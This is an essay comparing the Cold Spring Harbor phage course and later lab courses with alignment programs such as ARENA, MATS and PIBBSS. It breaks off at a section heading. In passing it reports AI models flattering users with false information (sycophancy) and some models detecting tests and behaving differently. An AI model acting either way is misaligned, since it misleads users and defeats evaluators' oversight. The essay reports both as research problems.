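# What historical summer research courses can teach alignment programs such as MATS, ARENA and PIBBSS

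## Alignment programs and five features of historical research courses

In the twentieth century, several short summer courses brought scientists from other fields into a new one. The best known is the bacteriophage course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, which from 1945 to 1970 taught physicists, chemists and others to experiment on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Short programs such as ARENA, MATS and PIBBSS now have a similar purpose in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

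Organizers of alignment programs must decide, as organizers of the older courses did, whether everyone should learn the same techniques, whether senior researchers need to be on site, and whether separate research groups should agree to study the same things, as phage researchers did in the 1940s. No published study seems to have compared the programs with the courses on all these points, so a comparison has to start from what the organizers of each wrote.

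### Why alignment recruits from other fields

Sycophancy is a small case of misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an AI model's tendency to flatter or validate its users, even when that means giving them false information. Developers do not intend to build this tendency, but they train models partly on human judgments. People compare answers and mark the better one, and training shifts the model toward answers of that kind. If the judges like agreement a little too much, the model's answers shift toward agreement.

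Psychologists know more about such judges than programmers do. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists possible human errors, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and asks how to keep them out of the training signal.

Researchers in other disciplines work on other parts of alignment. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its grant fund and selected 60. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who work on the design of rules and incentives. They will study, among other things, what an AI system should remember and what it should forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never had. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working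 on the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Current procedures produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford version follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict.

Recruiters give two reasons for looking outside the field. UK AISI's alignment team expects that many gaps in current approaches will turn out to be well-defined subproblems of existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, which a specialist could solve without first mastering the rest of alignment. Geoffrey Irving (2025), of the same institute, therefore invited experts in complexity theory and software verification to a conference, including people who had never worked on AI safety. The founders of PIBBSS instead made what they call an "epistemic bet" that parallels between intelligent behavior in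 natural and artificial systems will help researchers understand alignment. Those parallels may not hold, so an ecologist with an analogy needs somebody nearby who can tell whether it breaks down. A program therefore has to give the ecologist more support than a complexity theorist, who can take a precise subproblem home and prove results about it.

Alignment training relies on short programs rather than doctorates partly because universities were slow to take up the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe." According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers responded by building their own system of training, funding and publication. That system remains separate, although computer science departments have since become more receptive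 to alignment.

### What a newcomer has to learn

Physicists usually arrive with the mathematics ARENA asks for. For its autumn 2026 run, ARENA asked applicants to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and to program well in Python. Physicists tend to lack practice with neural networks, the kind of model behind current AI systems. A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples. ARENA's participants build networks, then a small language model, then work on training by reward, and then on testing.

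Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. In one simple result, researchers found a single unit in an image model that responds to Donald Trump. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) compares this to an older finding from brain research, a neuron in a human patient that responded to Jennifer Aniston.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation gives models software tasks that take human professionals anywhere from seconds to hours, and records how reliably the models finish them. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call evaluation an immature field, partly because some models can now detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem phage researchers did not have. After testing Anthropic's Claude 4.6,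 the evaluation group Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives Llama, Meta's language model, as an example. Researchers in different cities can each have an identical copy, examine its internals and alter it. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send in text and read what comes back, and the company may change or withdraw the model at any time. But Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones, depending on the skill.

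### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

Newcomers soon hear that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic." The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve, methods, and a standard for recognizing a solution. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods or what would count as success. On Kuhn's account, they then come to agree on one approach, and a period of "normal science" follows. This lasts until they have collected so many results they cannot explain that the approach falls into crisis and another replaces it.

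Suppose an alignment researcher removes a bad behavior from a current model and calls this progress. A colleague answers that a far more capable system might behave differently. They disagree about what the experiment was evidence of, and neither can run the experiment that would settle it, because the more capable system does not exist yet.

The label "pre-paradigmatic" may not fit every part of the field. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a network's behavior from its parts, inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience. Like neuroscientists before them, its researchers speak of a network "representing" things, disable a part to see what changes, and accept the discovery of a meaningful neuron as a contribution. But he grants that someone who sees the branch as part of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic, and that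 it still has no satisfactory definition of a "feature," which is what its researchers look for.

*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the opposite view, using a thought experiment about microprocessors. Engineers understand these chips completely, but a scientist who disabled their components one by one, as interpretability researchers do with neural networks, would learn almost nothing about how the chips are organized.

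The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Sharkey's evidence is that researchers share methods, and the microprocessor example shows that a shared method can fail to produce understanding. Course designers can easily arrange to teach everyone the same technique, but that does not prove the technique works. Researchers disagree about whether a field in this state should settle on common objects of study at all.

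### Three formats and three programs

Programs for newcomers come in three formats, distinguished by who decides what participants work on. In a taught course, the organizers set a syllabus that everyone follows. In a mentored fellowship, each fellow spends months on a research project and settles its direction with a mentor. In a project workshop, people who can already do research meet for days or weeks to work on a problem they bring or choose together.

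ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course in London that teaches the engineering skills for alignment work to about 30 people at a time. Over four to five weeks, participants program in pairs through a common set of exercises and finish with a one-week project.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a 10-to-12-week mentored fellowship in Berkeley and London. In *Autumn 2026*, MATS divides the work into streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Research managers help fellows plan and finish their projects.

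PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a roughly three-month fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with alignment mentors. The organization that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

Pure project workshops are rarer. The nearest example is a six-week residency in applied mathematics and alignment that PIBBSS and Iliad, a group for mathematical alignment research, announced for 2026. It provides mentors, though, which makes it more like a fellowship. The phage course was a bench course, a taught course in which students learn mainly by doing experiments themselves.

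Some differences between programs follow from their format. Thirty people on one syllabus can all run the same experiment, but that is hardly possible for thirty fellows with separate projects, so it would be odd to call its absence an oversight.

### What the evidence can show

The sources are mostly syllabi, annual reports, program reports and surveys, and nearly all come from the people who ran the courses. A syllabus is good evidence of what organizers asked everyone to do, but weak evidence of what participants learned and no evidence of what they did five years later.

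Program reports go further, but the organizers choose how to measure success. ARENA, for instance, judged its early 2026 run against four criteria of its own. Surveys are also often tiny. TARA, a part-time program in the Asia-Pacific region that uses ARENA's curriculum, reports that 60% of surveyed 2025 graduates (nine of fifteen) found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. One person more or fewer would move that figure by almost seven points, and graduates whom the organizers did not track may have fared differently.

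Larger numbers can still reflect whom a program admits as well as what it teaches. MATS states that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But it chooses its fellows from a very large pool (Transformer likens its admission rate to Harvard's), and many of them might have found such work without it. Neither TARA nor MATS compares its figure with one for similar people who did not attend.

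Outside scrutiny is also thin. Transformer reports that a tight circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, funds both MATS and ARENA. Transformer discloses in the same article that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the movement's most prominent funder.

These sources show fairly well how organizers arranged a program, but not whether a given arrangement caused anyone's later success. The tests below therefore concern arrangements, which a reader can check in a timetable, a staff list or a published paper. A feature that the documents don't mention should be recorded as "unknown" rather than "absent."

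### The five features and their tests

| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Every participant practices the same techniques, and groups elsewhere in the field use them routinely | Every participant practices them but few groups elsewhere do, or the field uses them but only some participants learn them | Techniques vary with the project or mentor |
| Standard research setup | All participants work on the same objects with the same measurements, and outside groups use both, by agreement or settled custom | Participants share objects and measurements only among themselves, or share just a tool with outside groups | Each project has its own objects and measurements |
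| Hands-on practice | Participants spend most scheduled hours on their own experiments, code or proofs | They do some of this, but lectures and reading take more time | Participants only listen, read and discuss |
| Senior mentors in residence | Established researchers live and work at the site for most or all of the run | Only some of the mentors do, or they visit for a few days | Participants reach them only by call or message, or not at all |
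| Bonds within the cohort | Participants live or work side by side throughout, and records show joint work or regular contact afterward | They are side by side but no record shows what followed, or they meet only for short gatherings | Participants work apart and seldom meet |

A shared core method is a small set of techniques that every participant learns and that the field then uses. Any bootcamp can teach its participants the same technique, but if nobody elsewhere uses it, they gain a skill without a common language with the rest of the field.

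The standard research setup, which is easily confused with the core method, is the set of objects, tools and measurements that separate research groups agree to use so that they can compare results. Two biologists may both be expert at growing bacteria but unable to compare their numbers because they grow different strains. Similarly, if everyone in an alignment program builds evaluations with the same software, but each person tests a different model and scores it in a different way, the program has only a partial setup. The setup counts as "present" only if one group's numbers can be interpreted by another group that had no part in producing them. A syllabus alone cannot establish this, so the test also requires looking at papers from outside the program.

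Hands-on practice means that participants do the field's work themselves. For a theorist that may mean writing a proof, so a laboratory or computer is not required. A program must devote hours to this work to qualify, because nearly every program includes at least some exercise.

A mentor in residence is an established researcher who lives and works at the course site while the course runs. A mentor who advises by weekly video call does not count, even if the advice is excellent, because fellows cannot overhear the mentor arguing with a colleague at lunch or ask for a quick look at a strange result. Teaching assistants count only if they are established researchers themselves.

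Bonds within a cohort (the people who take one run of a program together) are the hardest of the five features to observe. Documents record dormitories, shared offices and retreats, but these don't show that bonds formed. The test therefore also requires evidence of something lasting, such as joint papers, new research groups or reunions. This favors old courses, because their students had decades to leave such evidence and historians have had time to collect it, while alumni of a program that ended last month have had no chance to leave any.

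## The bacteriophage course at Cold Spring Harbor, 1945 to 1970

When Max Delbrück gave the first phage course in 1945, only a handful of people could do the experiments it taught. Delbrück, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, wanted to find out how living things copy themselves, and phages looked like a simple case. One particle infects a bacterium, and half an hour later about 200 come out. According to a 1993 memoir of him in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, he had spent nearly every summer since 1941 at Cold Spring Harbor, where Salvador Luria, A. D. Hershey and other phage researchers often joined him.

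The Long Island Biological Association, a local society, ran the laboratory. According to its *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945), some biologists were interested in phage work, but the number who really knew the techniques was "exceedingly limited." The laboratory therefore mailed a course outline to people who might want to learn, and six enrolled.

### Three weeks in 1945

The course ran from July 23 to August 11. Students experimented for half a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and spent half a day on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays evaluating and discussing their results. The outline included a warning to plan no other work. Delbrück had two assistants, A. H. Doermann and J. Reynolds, so there was one teacher for every two students.

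Applicants had to take an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The course had no biology prerequisite.

In the first laboratory period, students added a little phage to a growing culture of bacteria. The cloudy liquid cleared as the bacteria burst (lysis), then clouded over again as resistant survivors multiplied. They also counted the phages in a concentrated stock, and exposed other bacteria to so many phages that only resistant mutants could form colonies. Two years earlier, Luria and Delbrück had shown that bacteria acquire this resistance by mutation, a result that the National Academy of Sciences memoir calls a landmark. Finally, the students isolated a new phage from feces.

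In the second period, students watched lysis under a microscope and moved the resistant mutants to fresh plates. In the third, they transferred the mutants again to obtain pure stocks, then spent the rest of the period on antisera. An antiserum is blood serum from an animal that has developed antibodies to a particular phage, and it stops that phage from infecting bacteria. If it also stops a second phage, the two are probably related. Students measured how fast the sera worked and used the results to classify the phages.

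By the fourth period the mutant bacteria were ready. Students exposed them to several phages and recorded which phages each mutant resisted, giving them another way to group the phages. They also looked for mutant phages that could infect bacteria resistant to the original phages.

In the fifth period, students did a trial run of the one-step growth experiment, which measures how long a phage takes to multiply inside a bacterium and how many new phages come out. In the sixth, they tested what antiserum does to phages that have already attached to bacteria. They also practiced plating samples on a mixture of bacterial strains, a way to tell different phages apart. They repeated the growth experiment more precisely in the seventh period, and with several phages per bacterium in the eighth.

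In the ninth period, the students infected bacteria with two different phages at once. Delbrück had found that one phage then multiplies and the other does not, an effect he called mutual exclusion. He was still working on it that summer, looking for pairs that broke the rule because he hoped they would reveal the mechanism. When he infected bacteria with both T4 and T6, about 3% of the bacteria released both. Within three weeks, the students had gone from counting phages to doing an experiment whose results Delbrück could not yet explain.

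### From a plaque count to a yield

Phages are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, so researchers count them by the damage they do to bacteria. The researchers mix a diluted sample with bacteria, which grow into a cloudy layer on a plate of solid food. Wherever a phage has landed, its descendants kill the surrounding bacteria and leave a clear spot called a plaque. Delbrück first saw plaques when a colleague, Emory Ellis, showed him his phage experiments. Ellis also showed him phage growth curves, and recalled that Delbrück's first comment was "I don't believe it," according to the National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*.

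The field came to depend on this simple count. Gunther Stent, who took the course in 1948, later wrote that the plaque assay probably did more than "any other single factor" to make the development of phage research possible (quoted in *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means*).

Suppose a student dilutes a stock ten-million-fold, plates 0.1 ml of the result and counts 150 plaques. The diluted liquid contained 150 ÷ 0.1 = 1,500 phages per ml, so the stock contained 1,500 × 10,000,000, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰ phages per ml. If the student loses track of one tenfold dilution, the answer is wrong by a factor of ten. Chance adds a smaller error. A count of 150 typically varies by about its square root, 12, so a second plate could easily show 140 or 160.

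For a one-step growth experiment, the student might mix 10 million phages with 100 million bacteria in each ml and give the phages a few minutes to attach. The student then dilutes the mixture 10,000-fold to keep newly released phages from finding fresh bacteria, which limits the experiment to one round of multiplication. If all the phages have attached, 0.1 ml of the diluted mixture contains about 95 infected bacteria. Each one that has not burst before it is plated produces one plaque, because all its phages come out in the same place.

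After the burst, every phage can produce a plaque of its own, so the student must dilute the sample another hundredfold to make the plaques few enough to count. The student might then find 285 plaques, which means 28,500 phages in the original 0.1 ml. Dividing by the 95 infected bacteria gives a yield of 300 phages per bacterium.

Those numbers are invented, but Doermann got a similar yield in 1946, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1946). In bacteria infected with T5, his phage count stayed flat for about 37 minutes, then rose to 102 per infected bacterium by 45 minutes and about 300 by 55.

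Doermann then used the same measurement to find out how many phages the bacteria contained before they would normally burst. He added large amounts of T6, which can break bacteria open from outside. When he added it 15 minutes after infection, the yield never rose above 1.8 phages per bacterium. At 20 minutes it reached 14, and at 25 minutes 74. He tentatively concluded that few or no finished phages exist at 15 minutes but that some are complete well before the natural burst. Anyone who had done the fifth and seventh periods of the course could have followed his reasoning.

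### Why exponentials were on the test

In the invented example, 100 phages attached to 1,000 bacteria but infected only 95 of them, because a few bacteria received more than one. When phages attach at random, the number on each bacterium follows the Poisson distribution. If the average is m phages per bacterium, the share of bacteria with exactly k phages is mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!, and the share with none is e⁻ᵐ.

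| Average phages per bacterium | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 96.0% |

A student who wants single infections has to keep phages scarce. Even at an average of one phage per bacterium, roughly four in ten infected bacteria receive more than one. For the last period, two kinds of phage had to enter the same cell, so students needed plenty of both. With an average of five of each kind per bacterium, 98.7% of bacteria receive both.

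Only phages that attach count toward the average. Doermann added 40 T5 phages per bacterium because T5 attaches poorly. Even if only a tenth of them had attached, the average would have been four, and 98% of the bacteria would have been infected.

The 1945 outline gives no reason for the admission test, but a student uneasy with e⁻ᵐ could hardly have planned these experiments. Exponentials also describe how bacteria multiply and, at first, how antiserum inactivates phages. Stent's 1948 project was on the later stage of inactivation, when few active phages are left and the curve is no longer exponential.

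### What the phage treaty fixed

Until 1944, most phage researchers worked with viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. The National Academy of Sciences memoir says this made it almost impossible to build up a body of comparable results.

Delbrück negotiated an agreement, the "phage treaty," to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

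Researchers could now check one another's work. In 1945 Delbrück confirmed Hershey's discovery that T2 and a mutant of T2 do not exclude each other. The same summer Doermann tried and failed to repeat one of Delbrück's preliminary results. In 1947 Mark Adams and E. Racker of New York University used an optical instrument to follow the production of nucleic acid in bacteria infected with T2. They found the same steady increase that Seymour Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania had found by chemical analysis, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1947). If the two groups had used unrelated phages and got different results, they could not have told whether the method or the virus was responsible.

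Each group's by-products also became useful to the others. At the Carnegie Institution's genetics department next door, Milislav Demerec and Ugo Fano had cataloged mutants of strain B that resist particular T phages. With such mutants, a researcher could count one phage in a mixture of two. Doermann, for example, counted T5 on bacteria that T6 could not infect. The seven phages form 21 pairs, and Delbrück could test 16 of them for mutual exclusion. For the other five, nobody had bacteria that could distinguish the two phages. Reynolds, the course assistant, built a strain that resisted all seven phages. An intermediate strain resisted all but T6, which made it a quick test for T6.

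Even after agreeing on which phages and bacteria to use, laboratories could still have gotten contradictory results if they grew their bacteria in different media. Adams found in 1946 that strain B yielded 350 T5 phages per bacterium in nutrient broth and none in one chemically defined medium. T5 needed calcium, and when he added some to that medium, the yield rose to between 50 and 100.

### How the course spread it

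The course introduced newcomers to these shared materials as well as the techniques. The 1945 outline does not name the phages used, but the students plated on strain B, and most of the phage projects they did afterward involved the T phages.

Adams is the clearest case. He was already teaching bacteriology at New York University when he took the course in 1946. He stayed that summer to work on T5, and the next summer he taught the course with Delbrück. Cohen also took the course in 1946, and in 1948 he worked with Doermann on how T4 multiplies. The physicists Leo Szilard and Aaron Novick took the course in 1947 and then began crossing T2 with T4.

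A common set of phages let newcomers test their work against other people's data. Stent, for example, derived an equation for how antiserum inactivates phages and compared it with his own measurements on T3 and T5. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's report for 1948, the equation also fitted someone else's published measurements on T1.

Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the phage course and its successors with bringing new methods into laboratories around the world, and says that printed manuals extended the courses' reach. The laboratory's press published his article, so he is not an independent source, but the movements of Adams, Cohen and Stent fit his account.

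### What the treaty left out

Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student in chemistry at the University of Illinois, stayed on after the 1945 course to study one of the new phages that the class had found in feces. The phage was hard to grow. It formed no plaques without salt, and none on plates poured slightly too thin unless she had doubled the broth. It also did not clear a liquid culture in ordinary salted broth, so she could not make concentrated stocks in the usual way and had to wash phages off plates instead. By the end of the summer she had learned little about the virus itself, except that it was probably not a close relative of any T phage.

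In her report Margaretten suggested that common laboratory phages may be easy to handle because researchers discard "difficult" ones early. She was writing about laboratory strains in general and did not mention the treaty, but an agreement to study a few convenient viruses makes that kind of selection permanent. She also noted that some researchers look for phages that clear liquid cultures, while others, including her, look for phages that form plaques. Each method misses some viruses that the other finds, so finding the full variety requires both.

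Her experience can also serve as an argument for the treaty. She spent the summer working on salt, broth and thin plates while other researchers at the laboratory studied how phages multiply. If everyone had brought a different virus, many would have had summers like hers.

The seven treaty phages were also less varied than their number suggests. T2, T4 and T6 are so closely related that there was reason to treat them as a single biological entity, according to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*. T1 was the least studied. *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS* suggests this is because T1 has a history of destroying *E. coli* cultures and survives drying, which makes it a hazard in laboratories that grow *E. coli*.

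Later, researchers narrowed the set of phages further without any formal agreement. In the mid-1950s Seymour Benzer, who had come to the 1948 course from a physics department, began mapping the fine structure of two T4 genes. Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar then helped produce a large collection of T4 mutants, which other scientists could use freely. Researchers had favored T2 until then, but they moved to T4 because it now had better tools.

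Lysogeny was a more serious omission. Some phages can enter a bacterium without killing it and lie dormant. The bacterium passes them on to its descendants, where they may become active again much later. The T phages do not do this, so a researcher who studied only them would never encounter lysogeny.

It is harder to say how much attention the treaty diverted from lysogeny. The 1945 outline includes no experiment on lysogeny, and none of the ten seminars accompanying the 1948 course covered it. One important line of work on it came from Paris. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute met Delbrück's group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and "swallowed everything with enthusiasm," according to the National Academies Press. But he did not take the course, and he started on lysogeny only in about 1949. The delay is attributed to his other interests, not to the treaty.

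Any neglect was also temporary. Many members of the American group later worked for a time at the Pasteur Institute. By the end of the 1960s the annual phage meeting had grown so large that the organizers divided it into lysogenic and lytic parts, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *CSHL AR 1969* (1969). The treaty probably narrowed what Delbrück's circle studied for several years, but the field as a whole suffered less, partly because researchers such as Lwoff had no stake in the T phages.

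### Students, partners and teachers

| Year | Dates | Instructors | Assistants | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | July 23 to August 11 | Delbrück | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | July 15 to August 2 | Delbrück | 1 | 12 |
| 1947 | June 30 to July 19 | Adams and Delbrück | 2 | 15 |
| 1948 | June 28 to July 17 | Adams | 1 | 14 |

In 1946 the class doubled, and the students had to work in pairs to save materials. The Long Island Biological Association reported that this "turned out to be of great benefit to all," because it led students to teach one another. The students did much better work than the class of 1945, and Delbrück could add several more advanced experiments.

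Pairing may not fully explain the success. Several of the new students were already highly qualified in bacteriological research, and eight of the twelve had doctorates. There was also one teacher for every six students, compared with one for every two a year earlier, so a knowledgeable partner was more useful. Still, the organizers had introduced pairs only to economize and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits. ARENA's participants also work in pairs, at a keyboard.

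Most of the students had done research before but were new to phages. The class of 1945 included Stuart Mudd, a professor of bacteriology, and Philip Morrison of Cornell's physics department took the course with Szilard and Novick in 1947. Of the 47 people who took the first four courses, 30 were active researchers with doctorates, and most of the others were graduate students.

Karl Gordon Lark, who came to the course at eighteen, was an exception. Szilard, a former student of the course, advised him to take either it or a summer course in California. Lark wrote to Demerec, by then the laboratory's director, to ask for a job that would pay the tuition. Demerec had none but forwarded the letter to Adams, who accepted him, as Lark recalls in the University of Utah's *Karl Gordon Lark* (2015).

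Delbrück taught the first three courses, the third of them with Adams, who then took over. The organizers kept adding experiments to keep the course up to date with research. In 1948, for instance, they added one on how ultraviolet light affects phages. Luria, Doermann and Renato Dulbecco gave seminars that year, and so did three of the enrolled students.

Every year several students stayed at the laboratory for longer than the three-week course and did small research projects, many of which produced little. In 1945 Martha Baylor from Illinois and Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson from Iceland joined Reynolds to try out a compact electron microscope that its manufacturer had lent to the laboratory. At most 5% of their pictures were usable, and they concluded that the instrument was unsuitable for phages. Szilard and Novick could not answer their question about crossing T2 and T4. But newcomers whose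 experiments failed during the summer could consult an experienced phage researcher in the same building, which they could no longer do once they returned home.

### What became of the students

The course ran 26 times, and well over 400 people took it. Of about 130 who attended the first ten courses, at least 30 (about 23%) became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. This group is different from the 30 researchers with doctorates in the first four classes.

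This seems high for a three-week course, but it is hard to know what to compare it with. MATS's figure of 75% counts alumni who work in a field, which is a much easier standard to meet than recognition in it. Some students were also well into phage research before they arrived. Cohen seems to have been one, since he had a study involving T2 and T4 close to publication the year he took the course. The memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed these students' interest.

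Delbrück also organized a first phage meeting in Nashville in 1947, which eight people attended. The meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor from 1950 until 1981. Attendance stayed under 100 until the mid-1960s, but by 1969 the meeting filled a hall for 280 people and lasted a week.

In *The Development of a Scientific Specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins traced the ties among these researchers as they grew from a few people with a shared problem into a communication network, then a closer cluster of colleagues, coauthors and students, and eventually an established specialty. Historians disagree about how much molecular biology owes to the group, but his account of its growth fits the early class lists, in which one year's students became the next year's teachers, collaborators and recruiters.

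### The course on the five features

These ratings are for the first four courses, whose schedules, teachers and students the annual reports describe in most detail.

Hands-on practice and a shared core method were both present. Students spent half of the scheduled sessions at the bench and the other half analyzing their own results, which also counts as hands-on practice. Everyone learned to dilute, plate and count, and to run a one-step growth experiment, and phage researchers elsewhere used the same techniques routinely.

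The course had senior mentors in residence. Delbrück and Adams did their own research at the laboratory in the summers they taught, and Luria and Dulbecco were also working there in 1948. Students could watch them struggle with problems they hadn't solved, and in the ninth period of the 1945 course the whole class worked on one of Delbrück's unsolved problems.

The course also appears to have formed bonds within the cohort, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker. Students worked side by side for three weeks. Baylor and Sigurgeirsson, who came from different continents, also worked together on the microscope project in July and August 1945. The annual phage meetings then brought researchers together, though many attendees had probably never taken the course.

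The course used the standard research setup but did not create it. Delbrück had negotiated the treaty in 1944, when there were so few phage researchers that one person could persuade most of them to agree. The T phages and strain B were already in place when the first six students arrived. The organizers of a new program can copy the nine laboratory periods, the pairs and the seminars by themselves, but they would need the agreement of outside researchers to establish a standard setup.

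## Later science courses with and without a common experiment

By 1968, students in the phage course worked mainly on lambda instead of the treaty phages that Delbrück had persuaded everyone to study. Unlike those phages, lambda can lie dormant in its host. Harrison Echols of the University of Wisconsin and Ethan Signer of MIT taught the course, which was running for the twenty-fourth time. It still lasted three weeks, and its twenty students still learned by doing experiments.

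Some organizers of other summer courses gave up the common experiment, and a physics school in the French Alps had no experiments at all.

### How Watson revised a course list

In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968*, the new director, James Watson, asked whether the summer courses were still worthwhile. He kept the phage and bacterial genetics courses because he saw no decline in the students or in the problems they worked on. But he wanted to teach much more about the cells of higher organisms. He wrote that biologists might learn within a few years how a virus makes a normal cell malignant. He therefore split the laboratory's single course on animal cells and viruses into separate courses on growing animal cells, animal viruses and tumor viruses.

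The animal-cell course had already borrowed heavily from phage research. In 1968 its students counted viruses by their plaques, measured one-step growth curves and neutralized viruses with antibodies, as Delbrück's students had done with phages in 1945. A core method can evidently remain useful when researchers change what they study.

Delbrück and three colleagues taught a quite different course that summer, on how organisms sense the world. It used four unrelated organisms: bacteria that swim toward chemicals, a fungus that responds to light, a male silkworm moth that responds to the female's scent, and a mussel with touch-sensitive gills. The fifteen students included professors of physics and materials science. They had no organism in common, although all the experiments were quantitative. They proposed improvements, tried many of them during the course and took others home. Afterward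 Delbrück ran a workshop on just the fungus, Phycomyces, whose members searched for mutants and wrote a comprehensive review of the research. He seems to have been trying to get people to concentrate on one organism again.

Nearly everyone connected with the laboratory lived on site except during the annual symposium, and Watson wrote that "all of us" felt this must continue. He thought that differences of age and rank usually didn't matter in so small a community. But each added course left less room for summer investigators and for visitors who wanted to come and talk, and Watson expected the new animal-cell courses to cause "a ghastly housing crisis." He had plans for a residence for 32 more people and was looking for the money to build it. Without the residence, each extra course would have left fewer established researchers for the students to meet.

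### The cloning course and its manual

By 1979 the tumor virus course was attracting relatively few students. Creager, in *Recipes for recombining DNA*, says this was partly because most academic centers now had the know-how. Nancy Hopkins, one of the instructors, argued that Cold Spring Harbor should teach gene cloning instead. To clone a gene, researchers isolate it from an animal or plant, insert it into bacteria and let the bacteria copy it. Few laboratories could do this, and many wanted to. For the 1980 cloning course, 172 people applied for sixteen places.

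Hopkins taught it with Tom Maniatis, whose laboratory led the development of the techniques, and Ed Fritsch, a researcher there. For three weeks, the students worked at the bench during the day and heard 21 lectures, about half at nine in the morning and the rest at eight in the evening. Among other things, they learned to build a library (a collection of DNA fragments from one organism) and search it for a particular gene. Phages, which earlier students had come to study, were now a tool for carrying the fragments into the bacteria. Helen Donis-Keller, a course assistant, recalled that getting the experiments to work was a lot of trouble, even with the instructors' help.

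Gert-Jan van Ommen, a Dutch biologist, failed to get a place in 1980 but got one in 1981. When he returned to the Netherlands, he wrote a long report on the techniques and tricks he had learned and sent it to molecular biologists around the country. He said people were "over the moon" with it.

Watson arranged for something similar on a larger scale. Maniatis, Fritsch and Joe Sambrook, a tumor virologist at the laboratory, turned the course protocols into *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual*, published in 1982. They tried to include some of what an instructor tells a student whose experiment is going wrong, most of which a bare recipe leaves out. They explained enough of the biology for readers to work out why a procedure had failed, and they described the usual complications. Drawings showed where to put one's hands when pouring a gel. The manual also named brands of film and filter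 paper, gave dimensions for tanks that a local workshop would have to build, and suggested ways to save money on expensive enzymes. A plastic binding let the book lie flat on the bench.

Cold Spring Harbor sold 37,337 copies of the manual in 1983, more than all its other titles together, while the course admitted sixteen students a summer. The sales show only that biologists wanted the skill, but there is also evidence that they acquired it. One reviewer reported that the procedures "nearly always work," and during the 1990s researchers cited the manual more than 10,000 times a year. ARENA's exercises, which TARA teaches on the other side of the world, may likewise reach people who don't attend ARENA's own course.

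Donis-Keller, who later ran a laboratory of forty people, found that her group still had to test published protocols and often adjust the quantities. She compiled an in-house manual that named who had tested each protocol, so that everyone would work the same way and could trace a fault more easily. Manuals also go out of date. The second edition of *Molecular Cloning* was planned for 1984 but did not come out until 1989. In the meantime, other researchers had invented the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA in a test tube that transformed cloning. An instructor could have added the technique to the course the following summer.

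Materials spread along with the instructions, though less easily. Maniatis gave other researchers samples of his libraries, but each library was a limited supply, unlike a manual, which can be reprinted indefinitely.

Researchers who cloned genes shared bacteria, enzymes and vectors (the carriers that take DNA into a cell), but each cloned whichever gene interested them. They probably didn't need a treaty to settle on a common gene because a DNA sequence means the same thing in every laboratory, whereas a phage yield depends on the strain and the broth.

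### Synthetic biology without settled techniques

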